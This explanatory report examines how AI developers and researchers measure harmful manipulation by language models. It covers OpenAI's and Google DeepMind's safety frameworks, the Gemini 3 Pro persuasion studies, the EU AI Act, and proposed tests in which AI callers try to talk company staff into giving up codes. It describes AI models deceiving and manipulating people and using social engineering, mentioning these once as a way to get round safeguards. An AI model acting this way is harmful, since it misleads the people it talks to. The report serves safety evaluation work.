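Until April 2025, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of the dangers in its *Preparedness Framework*. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that recent models had already reached "medium" risk when the company stopped evaluating persuasion specifically. OpenAI now reserves the framework for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said persuasion risks did not fit these criteria and often needed society-wide solutions. It planned to address them by prohibiting the use of its products for political campaigning and by investigating misuse.

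The threshold is very high for fraud. Cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI in 2025 cost victims nearly $21 billion in total, so a model could make scams far more common and still cause too little damage to meet it. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be moving persuasion out of its core risks and might now treat it as a matter for society and regulators. In its framework, OpenAI still lists deception as a subject for research when a model might use it to get round safeguards, and it counts "successful social engineering attacks" among the steps an autonomous cyberattack might need.

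OpenAI has since listed harmful manipulation as a risk again, this time in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its obligations under Californian and European rules. The framework covers four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be for the last three, but says it is "still in the early stages" of an approach to manipulation. It sets no levels of manipulative ability, and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

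Monitoring how people use a model is useful because the damage from an influence campaign depends on who runs it and how many people it reaches, and a test before release can show neither. Anthropic found the dating-app network this way. But monitoring begins only once a model is in use, so a company that relies on it alone will not know before release whether a new model deceives people better than the last one did. Monitoring also misses downloadable models that people run themselves, and it seldom shows how many targets believed what they were told.

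OpenAI may change its approach again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026 because its Astra model had neared a critical threshold for cyberattacks, not for reasons related to persuasion.

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own. A model reaches this threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, making severe harm more likely. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the threshold but still labels it "exploratory". It gives no figure for "substantially", so outsiders cannot tell which result would reach the threshold.

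The studies of Gemini 3 Pro involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the financial version, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, talked to the model, and divided it again. They could then stake a small real bonus on their choice. Instead of talking to the model, a control group read cards that argued for one of the funds.

The model influenced investments most and choices between health supplements least. On one measure in the health study, people who talked to the model without the manipulative instructions were less likely than people who read the cards to become more confident in their view. The researchers point out that the health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. An AI can therefore get a weak result because the control it is compared with is persuasive. Results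 also varied by country, with statistically significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries, so a test in one country may not predict results in another.

These studies measure real choices as well as opinions, which few others do. But they lack a human persuader, so they cannot show whether the model persuades better than a person would. The cards are also not an active control. Some of the model's advantage may come from the conversation itself, since people can ask a chatbot about whatever they did not understand.

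Hackenburg and several co-authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Their experiments have features that Google DeepMind's lack, including skilled human opponents and an active control. But they measured persuasion in general, so a government that wants to know about fraud would need a version in which the persuader has to make people believe something false.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for complying with the Act, also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Researchers cannot ethically cause significant harm in an experiment, so they have to use small stakes or count manipulative tactics. Small stakes are the better choice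 on present evidence, because counts of tactics have not reliably predicted outcomes. But researchers would still need to show that results from an experiment where people can lose a one-dollar bonus apply to losses as large as a pension.

### Slow, costly and soon outdated

One objection to careful tests is that developers release models faster than researchers can test them. The four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues took about eight months, and a company that waited that long before each release would fall behind its competitors. OpenAI addresses this problem for other risks by running quick automated tests on every model and slower "deep dives" with human experts to check that the quick tests can be trusted.

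Relying on quick tests is sensible where they work, but there is little evidence yet that they work for manipulation. Google DeepMind researchers generated artificial conversations, with no human participants, and found more manipulative tactics in them than in conversations with real people. A developer that relied on such conversations could overestimate how often its model uses manipulative tactics and still not know how often they succeed. Researchers first need to run the slower experiments to find out which quick tests predict what people do.

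Paying the human callers would cost only about £4,000. Their 390 calls would take about 29 hours, or an hour and a half for each of 20 callers, and Hackenburg and colleagues paid professional canvassers £140 an hour. Persuading companies with nearly a thousand branches to take part, and getting their lawyers to approve, would be much harder. Once the companies had agreed, the organisers could test the next model with the same list of branches and the same scoring rules, but new codes. They should include some new human calls each time, since staff may have become warier.

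Results also go out of date at different rates. If an AI caller could get the code in 2026, one will still be able to in 2027 unless companies change their defences. A finding that AI callers nearly always fail may be out of date within months. Success rates can rise as models improve or fall as people learn.

Quick contests are still useful preparation for a careful test. A contest may provide the first evidence that a new kind of deception is possible. Contests also bring together the skilled callers researchers would need as a comparison, and they give a rough success rate, which the organisers of a larger test need to work out how many calls to make. They can also expose obvious faults, such as the bots' long pauses and repeated questions in 2025, before researchers pay for 975 calls.
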